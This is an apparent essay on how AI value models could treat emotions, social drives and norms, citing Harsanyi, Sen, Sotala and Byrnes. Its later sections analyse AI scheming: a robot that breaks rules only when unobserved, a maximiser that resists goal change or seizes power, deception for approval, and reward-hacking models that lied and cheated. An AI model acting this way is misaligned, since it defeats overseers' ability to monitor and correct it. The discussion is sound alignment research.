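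The same method could in principle remove anger. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, a ten-minute delay spent on a questionnaire raised acceptance of 2-euro offers from 16% to 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, 75% corresponds to a score gap of 1.1 in favour of accepting, and 16% to a gap of 1.7 in favour of refusing. A modeller could say that accepting is really worth 1.1 more than refusing, that fresh anger subtracts 2.8, and that only the 1.1 belongs in the value model. But the numbers fit just as well if refusing is really worth 1.7 more and the delay adds 2.8 of complacency. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming from the start what form the bias took, and a later proof showed that some such assumption is needed to separate bias from value using behaviour.

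### Setting aside suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to avoid claims about a person's hidden true utility. They start from the choices people make under different conditions, such as the time of day or the way the options are presented. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. When choices conflict, the rule gives no ranking. For a student who agreed to tell a story and then refused, it ranks neither telling the story nor staying seated above the other.

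To say more about what a person wants, an economist has to set some choices aside, and Bernheim and Rangel wanted a strict test for doing so. They would discard a choice if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone picks x when they hear the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the choice of x. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain step in front of cars because they looked only to the left, we shouldn't infer that they wanted to be hit. Where hard evidence is missing but reasonable people agree that conditions were bad for clear thinking, Bernheim and Rangel call the choice "provisionally suspect". Anyone who disagrees can put it back and see whether the conclusions change.

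This test excludes some emotional choices. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that cues linked to past use, such as the sight of drug paraphernalia, make an addict's brain miscalculate how rewarding the drug will be. They would therefore ignore choices made around such cues and go by what the addict chooses elsewhere, such as committing in advance to stay away. The test might also exclude the waitress's choice, if panic kept her from noticing that the people around her could help.

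An angry responder in the ultimatum game, by contrast, has misunderstood neither option. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a circumstance that affects how good an option is, rather than a distortion, since a sandwich does more for someone who is hungry. Their framework allows moods to work the same way, so turning down an insulting offer may be worth more to someone who is angry. For severe anxiety attacks, they would similarly ask what a person with the same unpleasant feelings would choose if their ability to decide were intact. This removes only the effect of impaired decision-making and still counts the feelings. I find this the most defensible form of the distortion view, but it is much narrower than a rule against anger, fear and envy.

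### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why people regret time spent on platforms that are sincerely trying to please them. The platforms mistake what people consume for what they want, like a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps emptying it, even though the guest hopes the host will take it away.

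Their model splits each user into two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post or video and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. A visit therefore has a stretch that the user values, followed by a stretch in which the user is merely stuck:

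average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. The table shows the results when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Average length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
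| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

The middle two rows have the same visit length, but the user gets twice as much out of one as the other. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If it can change only moreishness and tries to make visits as long as possible, it will end up in the last row, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If p rises any further, the user quits without warning.

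In this model, if moreish content is also more valuable, a moderate amount of it can leave users better off. The mathematics would be the same whether the impulse was outrage at a politician or envy of a friend's holiday. But the model cannot justify siding with the reflective self, because Kleinberg and colleagues adopt that self's point of view as a premise.

Recent authors are less confident that people have a fixed set of true wants beneath their impulses. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also divide preferences into layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values. They argue that every layer changes over time, partly through contact with AI systems. A recommender that corrects for this week's impulses may still be shaping what its user will value next year. They want designers to manage that influence so that people's values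 develop without manipulation and in ways those people endorse on reflection. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, discusses a proposal to record the reasons behind a preference, because a bare preference may be the product of addiction or manipulation. Recorded reasons would help interpret a refusal in the ultimatum game, since a player may refuse because the split was an insult or because they were in a foul mood. However, people can be wrong about their reasons, and can make them sound better for whoever is asking.

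### Spite, envy and the wish for respect

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between people's manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. True preferences are the ones the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social decisions to follow true preferences, but to exclude antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

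Harsanyi argues that, for a utilitarian, other people's preferences matter morally because of our general goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of ill will. He therefore excludes only the hostile part of a spiteful person's personality from moral consideration. The person still belongs to the moral community, and their wishes for food, friendship or rest count as much as anyone's.

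Status is a good test case because people gain it partly at one another's expense. Harsanyi did not regard the wish for it as antisocial. In a later essay, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he listed social status and other people's respect among the things people really want, and added that they want actual respect, not the illusion of it. But he rejected as "spurious" the tastes people adopt because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. If someone claims to love opera in order to impress colleagues, a value model should count their real wish for respect and ignore their spurious wish for opera tickets.

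Wanting respect also differs from envy. Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, argues that envy requires a sense of being in an inferior position, and criticises an economic model in which people who are ahead can feel it too. People at any level can want respect, and one person can often gain it without anyone else losing it. Suppose two colleagues are up for promotion. One who would be happy to see both promoted wants recognition, but if she would rather see neither promoted than both, she wants the other to fail, and Harsanyi's exclusion applies.

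Rank is harder, because only one person can come first. A runner who wants to win needs everyone else to lose, but she doesn't have to want that for its own sake, and she may feel cheated if her main rival drops out with an injury. It seems reasonable to count her wish to win. But when we add up the gains and losses of all the runners, the others' losses will cancel much of what she gains in rank.

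Applying Harsanyi's exclusion requires knowing people's motives, which often can't be inferred from their choices. For example, when people give up money to refuse an unfair offer, some researchers call it "altruistic punishment". *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* recommends calling it "spiteful" when the person refusing is the one who received the offer, and keeping "altruistic" for people who punish on behalf of others. Harsanyi's rule removes the refusal from the value model if it is spite, but if it is a defence of fairness, removing it would delete one of the values the model ought to learn. Resentment is a doubtful item on his list for the same reason, since a tenant who resents a landlord for keeping the deposit may be right. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed a more general rule, that we are obliged to respect only people's legitimate interests, but Harsanyi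 noted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for identifying them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward, and left it for another occasion.

### Emotions as evaluations

The tenant's case points to a deeper objection. If emotions carry evaluations, a model that subtracts them will throw away some of what it was meant to learn. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that emotions are judgements about what matters to a person's life. Being angry partly means thinking that someone has done wrong, and grieving partly means thinking that something of great value is gone. The neurologist Antonio Damasio came to a related conclusion from patients whose brain injuries had dulled their emotions but left their intelligence largely intact. They could reason about their options, yet they made ruinous decisions in their own lives.

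Experiments on punishing unfairness give some evidence of how much emotion adds to reward in explaining behaviour. Reinforcement learning explains behaviour through reward prediction errors, the gaps between the reward people expected and the one they got. In 2021, researchers at Brown University compared these with emotion prediction errors, the gaps between how people expected to feel and how they felt. They ran four experiments with 1,016 participants. In the first, 364 people played the ultimatum game online, either for themselves or on behalf of an anonymous responder. Before each offer, they predicted how much they would get and marked on a grid how pleasant and how stirred up they would feel. After seeing the offer, they marked how they actually felt, then accepted or refused it.

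Both kinds of error predicted refusals, but errors about how an offer would feel predicted them better than errors about money. On a common scale, each unit by which the money fell short of expectations roughly tripled the odds of refusing, while each unit by which the offer felt less pleasant than expected multiplied the odds by nearly seven. The two errors were closely related, but neither fully accounted for the other.

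The comparison depends on including people's expectations, though. When the researchers looked only at what people received and how they felt, the money predicted choices better. In a follow-up with brain recordings, *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues reported distinct signals for the two kinds of error. In a December 2025 commentary, *Emotion and prediction errors*, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues noted that when the analysis of the follow-up's behavioural data included both the feeling and the error, how people felt about the offer predicted their choices by itself. The feeling, rather than the surprise, may therefore be what helps predict choices. They add that the two are hard to separate, because someone reporting how an offer feels may already be taking their expectations into account.

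These results count against a value model based only on money. They do not settle whether anger is a value or a distortion, because both views predict the same data. People who want to subtract anger can say the experiments measured how strongly it influences choices, while those who see it as a judgement can say they measured how unfair people found the offer.

### Who decides which emotions count

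A defender of the distortion view doesn't have to reject every emotion. A parent may be glad of the fear that made them pull a child out of the road, but ashamed of shouting at the same child an hour later. On reflection, people often endorse some of their feelings and disown others. A value model could follow their verdict, keeping guilt about a broken promise and discarding envy of a friend's success if that is how the person sorts them. This answers much of Nussbaum's objection, because the judgements in emotions can be mistaken, and people can correct them as they correct their other beliefs.

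The person who has the emotions is the obvious one to do the sorting. Harsanyi insisted on this, for moral reasons and because he could not see how an outsider's values could be a better standard. If an addict seriously wants to quit, and shows it by seeking medical help, that is the addict's real preference, even if the addict usually gives in to the urge. If the addict concludes after careful thought that quitting isn't worth it, we have to accept that too.

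But people usually do their sorting when they are calm, and the empathy gap suggests that calm people misjudge what strong feelings are like. Asking them to choose which of their choices should count has the same problem. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people also make this choice at a distance from the temptation, so it is not a neutral way to decide between the distant choice and the one in the moment. Asking them about that choice in turn raises the same problem again.

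When a machine corrects people's preferences, it relies on someone else's judgement. Harsanyi observed in a footnote that people who work out their own informed preferences, using the best information they have, will arrive at the preferences they already hold. Only someone who believes they know more than those people do can see a gap between what they want and what they would want if better informed. For a value model, this is usually the developer, who decides which biases to include and which conditions look suspect. Putting disputed choices back and checking what changes, as Bernheim and Rangel do, would at least show users where such a decision makes a difference.

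Social standing complicates the sorting further, because people also care what others will think of the feelings they endorse. Few would tell an interviewer that they stand by their envy. Even in private, they may favor the verdict an admired friend would approve of. This is especially likely if Steven Byrnes is right that the brain has an innate Approval Reward, a signal that makes people feel good when they are approved of or imagine being approved of. If so, the wish to impress would already have helped form the values people use to judge that wish.

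## Values as products of emotion and social drives

If the wish for approval helps form people's values, it has already shaped their wants by the time anyone sorts them into real ones and distortions. Some researchers think a value model should describe how wants form and change, which even a carefully corrected list of wants leaves out.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses an example from American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Once airplanes existed, every flight was a possible trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A record of landowners' preferences from before the airplane might have shown that they wanted all the space above their land. To predict that they could accept planes overhead, a model would need to represent why they wanted that space,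 and that a plane at 10,000 feet takes away very little of what they cared about.

### Feelings attached to concepts

Sotala starts from the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. A reward is a signal the learner receives now, such as pain or a sweet taste. The value of a situation is the reward the learner can expect from there on, so a situation with no reward of its own can still have a high value if it leads somewhere good. Through learning, earlier situations take on some of the value of the situations they lead to. For example, suppose someone is terrified of snakes, and each situation takes on nine tenths of the value of the next. If meeting a snake has a value of −10, a trip to the zoo gets a value of −9, an invitation to the zoo −8.1, and a party where someone might suggest the zoo about −7.3. Therapists describe fears that spread in much this way.

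Sotala defines human values as concepts that group together situations in which a person was rewarded, and that the person now values for their own sake. The brain stores a concept's value at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking about the concept. For example, a person who fears snakes can come to find even the word "zoo" unpleasant.

Emotions supply some of the rewards, because they feel good or bad in themselves. They also help the learner recognise similar situations. Losing a first love and losing a favourite toy have little in common physically, but a child who appraised the toy as something precious and gone for good has already learned something about the later loss. In a simulation that Sotala cites, an artificial learner with simple appraisals learned faster than a standard one, because the appraisals gave it feedback on its progress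 before it reached its goal.

The brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and liking it. Sotala focuses on liking and discounts cravings that bring no pleasure, suspecting that they are closer to compulsions than to values.

A machine using this definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them. For a situation the person has never faced, it would estimate how rewarding life there would be, and so how the person would come to value it. One danger is that the machine could score well by rewriting the person's brain to enjoy everything. To prevent this, Sotala proposes judging the machine's actions by the person's current values. But Sotala also suggests that the machine might nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their current values allow it. A model of how values form can also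 be used to change them, and this safeguard protects people only from changes that their current values oppose.

Sotala acknowledges that the definition is too general to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own deeper wishes. In a children's game called Less Is More, players point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they know this will get them the tray with two. Their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala's map of feelings would show that they like treats, but it wouldn't explain why they keep pointing at the wrong tray.

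### A reward for being liked

Sotala gave only a partial list of what the brain finds rewarding. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has tried to work out how the social rewards operate.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, mainly the cortex, builds a person's knowledge from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions in the genes and issues rewards, such as pleasure for eating when hungry. Genes can specify a reward for sugar because the tongue detects it. It is much harder to see how they could specify a reward for hearing that the head of department liked your talk, since each brain stores that thought in its own way.

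Byrnes thinks the steering part manages this with crude tools. It has built-in detectors for faces, voices and eye contact. When one of them fires, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second and attends to the other person. From its own experience, it has already learned which thoughts go with feeling pleased, and in that moment the same learned link picks up how pleased the other person seems. The steering part then issues a reward. Byrnes presents this as a circuit diagram, but as a rough formula it is

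reward = friendliness × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so an enemy's pleasure feels bad. Importance is the jolt of alertness the other person causes. Suppose a neighbour and a boss both have a friendliness of 1, and both look pleased, with a pleasure of 2. If the neighbour has an importance of 1 and the boss has an importance of 3, the neighbour's smile is worth 2 and the boss's is worth 6.

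According to Byrnes, the wish to be liked comes from when the detectors fire, not from a term in the formula. They fire strongly when someone makes eye contact or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. The brain therefore learns to seek out people who are pleased while thinking about you. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the resulting rewards into four kinds.

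| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy and the drive for approval can conflict. Sympathy alone would give people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks the drive for approval usually stops them, because they would be ashamed to be the kind of person who does that.

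### Approval from people who aren't there

Much of the theory depends on how rewards spread from real events to imagined ones, which Byrnes explains using the example of a spider. The steering part can make the sight of a big spider unpleasant. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would feel better as soon as they shut their eyes, and would learn to deal with spiders that way. Byrnes argues that the brain also learns which thoughts go with spiders, and that those thoughts set off the same unpleasant signal, so people still find it unpleasant to know the spider is there even with their eyes shut.

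Imagining that a friend would be impressed produces a faint version of the reward for actually impressing them. This effect might fade if the brain kept learning from occasions when nobody was there to react. Byrnes proposes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that it persists because the brain updates its model of people mainly when people are present, and at other times uses the model without correcting it. He guesses that some people turn their attention to how others see them 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he calls the resulting feeling pride.

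Byrnes traces much of social life to this one signal. People seek credit and avoid blame because they want others to be pleased with them. They seek status because it feels good to be around people who admire them. They also follow norms when nobody is watching. Someone who spills coffee in an empty office kitchen may wipe it up because leaving it would feel slightly shameful, even if no one could find out who spilled it. This motive may be weak, and Byrnes expects people can overcome it when they are confident they won't be caught.

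The same signal may help people stick to long plans. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of someone saving for a car they will buy in three months. Byrnes thinks the reward usually starts at once, because the saver is proud of being sensible and tells friends about it, or imagines doing so, even though it looks as if they are putting up with something unpleasant now for a later reward.

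He also thinks approval is the main source, though not the only one, of people's wishes about their own wishes. Suppose someone enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, they will probably say they really want to walk and call the reading an addiction. Among bookish friends, they will probably say the opposite and call the walks restlessness.

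### Did evolution aim people at status?

Byrnes's theory is also relevant to a dispute about how precisely evolution can shape what people want. AI researchers often cite contraception as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a desire for sex, which condoms let them satisfy without having children. A machine trained towards one goal might similarly pursue something that only coincided with that goal during training.

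*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* uses social status as a counterexample. What counts as high status varies from military success to technical skill, but people learn to recognise it wherever they grow up. Some pursue status for decades in careers that did not exist when the drive for it evolved.

After heavy criticism, a restatement dropped the suggestion that this was good news for AI but kept the narrower claim that evolution can give people an abstract goal as well as a taste for particular sights and sensations. A heterosexual man may still find a woman attractive after learning that she is infertile, because he responds to her looks, which indicated fertility in the past, rather than to fertility itself. By contrast, it is hard to list sights and sounds that people want in place of prestige, which they seek even on internet forums where nobody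 sees anyone's face.

Critics replied that this explanation is fitted after the fact to the desires people happen to have, and that if people had evolved slightly different ones, we would now call those the wish for status. One commenter pointed out that grooming is a mark of status among some primates, but that learning this had not made him want to be groomed. Another objected that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

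Byrnes agrees that the question may be badly defined. In his theory, genes never specify status. The signal starts with the reactions of people who are physically present and spreads to similar situations, such as a forum. It works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" use the same concept. He sees no comparable mechanism for a goal like passing on one's genes.

The critics have a good case against saying that evolution hit its target, but the narrower claim largely holds, since people spend years pursuing something that no single sense can detect. The dispute also matters for how a value model represents social standing. Byrnes expects approval and status to diverge if people become addicted to digital friends who flatter them. A model with a fixed term for status would give the flattery no weight, since it doesn't raise anyone's standing, whereas a model of the approval signal would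 predict that people will enjoy it and return to it.

### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding thoughts

Most value models have no counterpart to Approval Reward, because they score only what can be seen from outside. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a machine's visible actions and the state of the world. Ordinary reward models are behaviorist in this sense, since they take in text and return a number. Approval Reward also responds to what a person is thinking, so a plan to cheat can feel bad before the person acts on it.

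Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice their robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, rather than to develop the pride in following them that we might hope for.

For example, suppose the robot has 100 chances to break a rule. Each violation gains it 1 point, but its owner would notice 80 of them and take away 10 points each time.

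| Policy | Visible behaviour only | With a penalty of 2 for each plan to break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 0 | 0 |
| Always break the rules | 100 − 800 = −700 | −700 − 200 = −900 |
| Break the rules only when unnoticed | 20 | 20 − 40 = −20 |

If the reward depends only on behaviour, the sneaky robot does best. Punishing it more heavily when it gets caught changes nothing, because it only breaks rules when it won't get caught. A penalty for planning to break rules makes honest obedience the best policy, but it requires something that can read the robot's plans. Byrnes argues that the brain's own reward system does this in people.

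Byrnes compares the sneaky robot to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, a learned dislike of escaping will not keep the prisoner inside. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward. But the argument does show why a record of good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives.

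The die-rolling model described earlier has a similar weakness. Its players care how far the audience thinks they overstated the roll. A player who could forge convincing proof of a five would therefore lose nothing by lying, although a player who felt ashamed of planning to deceive the audience would still have a reason not to.

### Which machines would have it

Whether future AI systems will have anything like Approval Reward depends, for Byrnes, on how people build them.

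Language models learn to imitate human writing, so they pick up some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Optimists find this hopeful, while pessimists think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, but he worries that heavy reinforcement learning on top of the imitation could erode the good behaviour. He noted in 2025 that models trained to get checkable answers right had often lied and cheated.

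A system that gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one into the reward function. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do this. Even a good copy of the human signal might work differently in a machine, which does not grow up in a human body among people.

The third case is the utility maximiser of decision theory, which chooses whatever leads to the best future. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward doesn't fit into this framework under the usual assumptions. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer will try to keep that goal, because having it helps bring about a cure, and will resist anyone who tries to change it. People are often happy for their values to change, and may even admire someone who has changed their mind.

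If a machine scores only how things turn out, and wants humans to end up in control, it could seize power now and hand it back later. To rule this out, it would have to care whether humans stay in control throughout. A utility function over whole histories could express that, or the value of acting honestly at every step. But with no limit on what counts as a good history, such a function can fit any behaviour, so we could no longer predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises utility.

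### Doubts about the theory

Nobody has found the brain circuit at the centre of the theory. Byrnes says he is confident in the theory's general picture of the brain, but he calls his specific accounts of compassion and the wish to be liked speculative and "oversimplified at best". In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he asks for experiments and maps of the brain's wiring to test what he calls "armchair hypothesizing". One experiment would locate the brainstem's face detector and trace which cells it signals. The May 2026 version of his paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still has "a sketch" in its title. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the science magazine Asterisk, praises his work as a "remarkable synthesis" of the research on how the brain trains itself, but this is not evidence that the circuit exists.

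Everyday behaviour can't confirm Byrnes's theory. A rival theory holds that people want prestige and treat everything else as a means to it. Byrnes thinks his own theory is more accurate, but that the two predict more or less the same behaviour. He also accepts that several circuits could produce what he attributes to one.

A reader also argued that approval alone can't explain how people began to punish those who break norms. Getting angry at a liar makes someone look honest only if people already know that honest people get angry at liars. Before that pattern existed, punishing a liar would have impressed nobody.

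Byrnes answered in two steps. First, punishment can begin without any concern for approval. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth pushes their parents towards sushi, Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy and lashes out. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry at whoever does things they dislike. Second, anger can then serve as a signal. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, so Carol gets angry at a liar and expects Doris to conclude that Carol values honesty too. The answer is plausible, but it depends on a further mechanism that makes people see those who get in their way as enemies, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked that out in detail.

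For AI, the most serious worry is that a machine that wants approval might get it by deceiving people. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes replies with the example of Alex, who admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh to think him honest, and could probably trick him into thinking so. The real Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked, but the Hugh that Alex imagines is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of the plan. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex before he acts on it, which gives him a reason to drop it.

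This reply covers only part of the problem. As Byrnes acknowledges, Approval Reward also makes people want to impress real friends tomorrow, which can lead to ordinary scheming. The imagined Hugh also can't judge a plan that the real Hugh would not understand, such as one involving undiscovered physics. And as one commenter objected, nothing corrects the imagined Hugh if he drifts away from what is actually good.

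People may even be able to choose a more lenient judge of their own behavior. Another commenter wrote that he had replaced the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character he chose. He had been "pathologically selfless" before and now felt proud of doing things for his own benefit. This is one man's account of his own mind, but it suggests how a machine able to edit itself might get around its conscience. The approval signal could also fail more simply, if the machine regarded humans as unimportant. Importance multiplies everything else in the formula above, so such a machine would hardly care what humans thought.

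The desire for approval can make people behave worse as well as better. Someone whose friends wear baggy jeans may take pride in mocking a stranger in skinny ones. The same desire also leads people to soften bad news, and powerful people to surround themselves with flatterers. Language models can learn flattery from human feedback without any such drive. Byrnes doesn't propose to copy human drives into machines unchanged, and compares himself to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird. He has no finished design, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he describes his latest ideas as badly in need of scrutiny.

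Even a perfect account of how emotion and social drives produce values wouldn't determine which values an AI system should favor. A teenager whose friends admire honesty may grow up proud of being honest, and one whose friends admire ruthlessness may grow up proud of being ruthless. The same social signal would explain both, so anyone who wants an AI system to favor honesty needs a reason beyond that signal.

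## Values as norms, reasons and roles instead of preferences

One possible reason to favour honesty comes from what people owe one another. Someone who owes a friend 50 dollars can't settle the debt by giving 50 dollars to charity, even if the charity would make better use of it. Only the friend can forgive the debt. Responsibility and social standing often hold between particular people in the same way, and they determine who may demand an explanation, who may complain and who may let the matter drop. A score for how well things turned out doesn't represent these relationships or the rights that come with them.

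Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore start from norms, a community's shared standards of conduct, and from the reasons people give each other. They think turning these into preferences discards the information that is most important for a value model to learn.

### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the best-known argument for this view in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) and *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). In his example, a fruit basket with one apple left reaches a dinner guest. The guest would like the apple but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one.

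No fixed ranking of outcomes fits both of the guest's choices, because the first puts "nothing" above "an apple" and the second puts "an apple" above "nothing". Sen called this menu dependence, because the choice between two options depends on what else is on offer. Rabin's couple, choosing between opera and boxing, needed two rankings because the woman's beliefs about the man's motives changed, whereas here only the contents of the basket change.

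Allowing for random error doesn't help. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, under the Boltzmann rule the relative chances of picking two options don't depend on the other options. Say the guest leaves a last apple nine times out of ten, so taking nothing is nine times as likely as taking the apple. If we add a second, equally good apple, taking nothing is still nine times as likely as taking either one. The rule therefore predicts that the guest will take nothing 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time, when a real guest would nearly always take an apple.

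Choices can also depend on who is choosing. Sen observed that a guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to grab it, even though they would end up in the same chair either way. Similarly, someone who happily puts their own savings into a friend's restaurant may refuse to invest money they hold in trust for a niece, because the niece could fairly ask them to justify it.

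Sen described such people as choosing in two steps, first ruling out the options that a norm forbids and then picking the best of the rest. The dinner guest always ranks an apple above nothing, but when only one apple is left, the norm rules it out. Sen did not conclude that such people are irrational or impossible to model.

### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept, because it means only that one option ranks above another. Thick concepts, such as health, humour or helpfulness, both describe and evaluate something. "Loyal" and "shameful" are also thick. When we call someone loyal, we are saying that they stood by a person who was relying on them, and we are usually praising them for it.

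The reasons behind a preference matter when circumstances change. Two employees might both defend their manager at every meeting, one out of loyalty and the other in hope of promotion. Their preferences look identical until the manager loses power. A model that had learned only their preference rankings would have no basis for predicting which of them will keep defending the manager.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep preferences as evidence but model how people construct them. In their proposal, a person evaluates each option under several concepts, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may rank neither above the other, without regarding the two as equal. If the options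 were equal, an extra 100 dollars on one side would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. A single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

They also think engineers misdescribe what reward models learn. Raters comparing two answers for helpfulness or truthfulness are usually judging which is the better answer of its kind, not which one they want for themselves, much as a dog show judge can pick the best poodle without wanting to own one. On this reading, the ratings are evidence about a standard that the AI system should aim to meet.

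The standard a system should meet depends on its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume to know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the values behind a request and refuses to harm other people. An assistant that only maximises reward may fall short of this. If it earns 9 points for summarising emails and 5 for answering medical questions, it earns more by steering the user towards emails.

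### Asking people what they attend to

Several recent proposals try to represent norms and reasons in a form that a machine can use. The following case will illustrate them. A nurse, Maya, discovers that her colleague Tom gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient slept until the effects wore off and suspects nothing. Tom already has a warning on his file, and he begs Maya to keep the error out of the record. She asks an AI assistant to help her write up the shift without mentioning the error.

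A model that scores only outcomes could easily score hiding the error higher than disclosing it, because the patient is well either way and silence spares Tom. But the patient relies on the record being true, and Tom has no right to give that up on the patient's behalf.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cases need "thick models of value", which give values and norms an explicit structure. It rejects preferences because they lump lasting values together with cravings and social pressure, and rules in plain language because they are too open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, for example, "be helpful" could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

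A model could add structure by admitting only values that are part of living well and excluding mere means, such as getting rich. It could require that a real community practises a norm, or that the norm serves a purpose, such as letting people with different interests live together. It could also require a new value to improve on an old one. Edelman and colleagues compare such limits to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like.

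Their most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method that represents a value as a list of things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people to identify their values, for example by asking how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one, citing the Bible. On reflection, they found they cared whether she could talk to trusted people with more life experience and connect the decision to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone in that situation would become wiser by moving from one value to another. Each judgement adds an arrow to a graph, and an algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that participants considered wiser.

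For Maya's case, the interviewer might talk to nurses across the hospital. One says she values loyalty and explains that she looks at whether colleagues can admit a mistake without losing their jobs. Another looks at whether patients can find out what happened to them. If most participants think a nurse grows wiser by moving from "shield colleagues from punishment" to "help colleagues own up safely", the arrow points to the second value.

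A model can treat norms separately, as filters on plans. A norm against false records rules out the plan to hide the error. Maya could still report Tom behind his back, or urge him to report himself and go with him. Loyalty favours the second plan. These are Sen's two steps again, and they let loyalty affect the choice without outweighing the patient's claim to a true record.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is good evidence that people accept the method, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wise. The arrows also compare two items, as ordinary preference data does, so fashion and social pressure could affect them too. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

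### What a person like me does here

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, begin with behaviour instead of values. They doubt that society has a shared goal for AI to discover, and ask how people live together while disagreeing. They argue that people do this through a sense of what is appropriate. A person facing a decision works out what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The speaker's role can matter as much as the words. For example, someone may joke about their own father's faults but take offence when a friend agrees too heartily.

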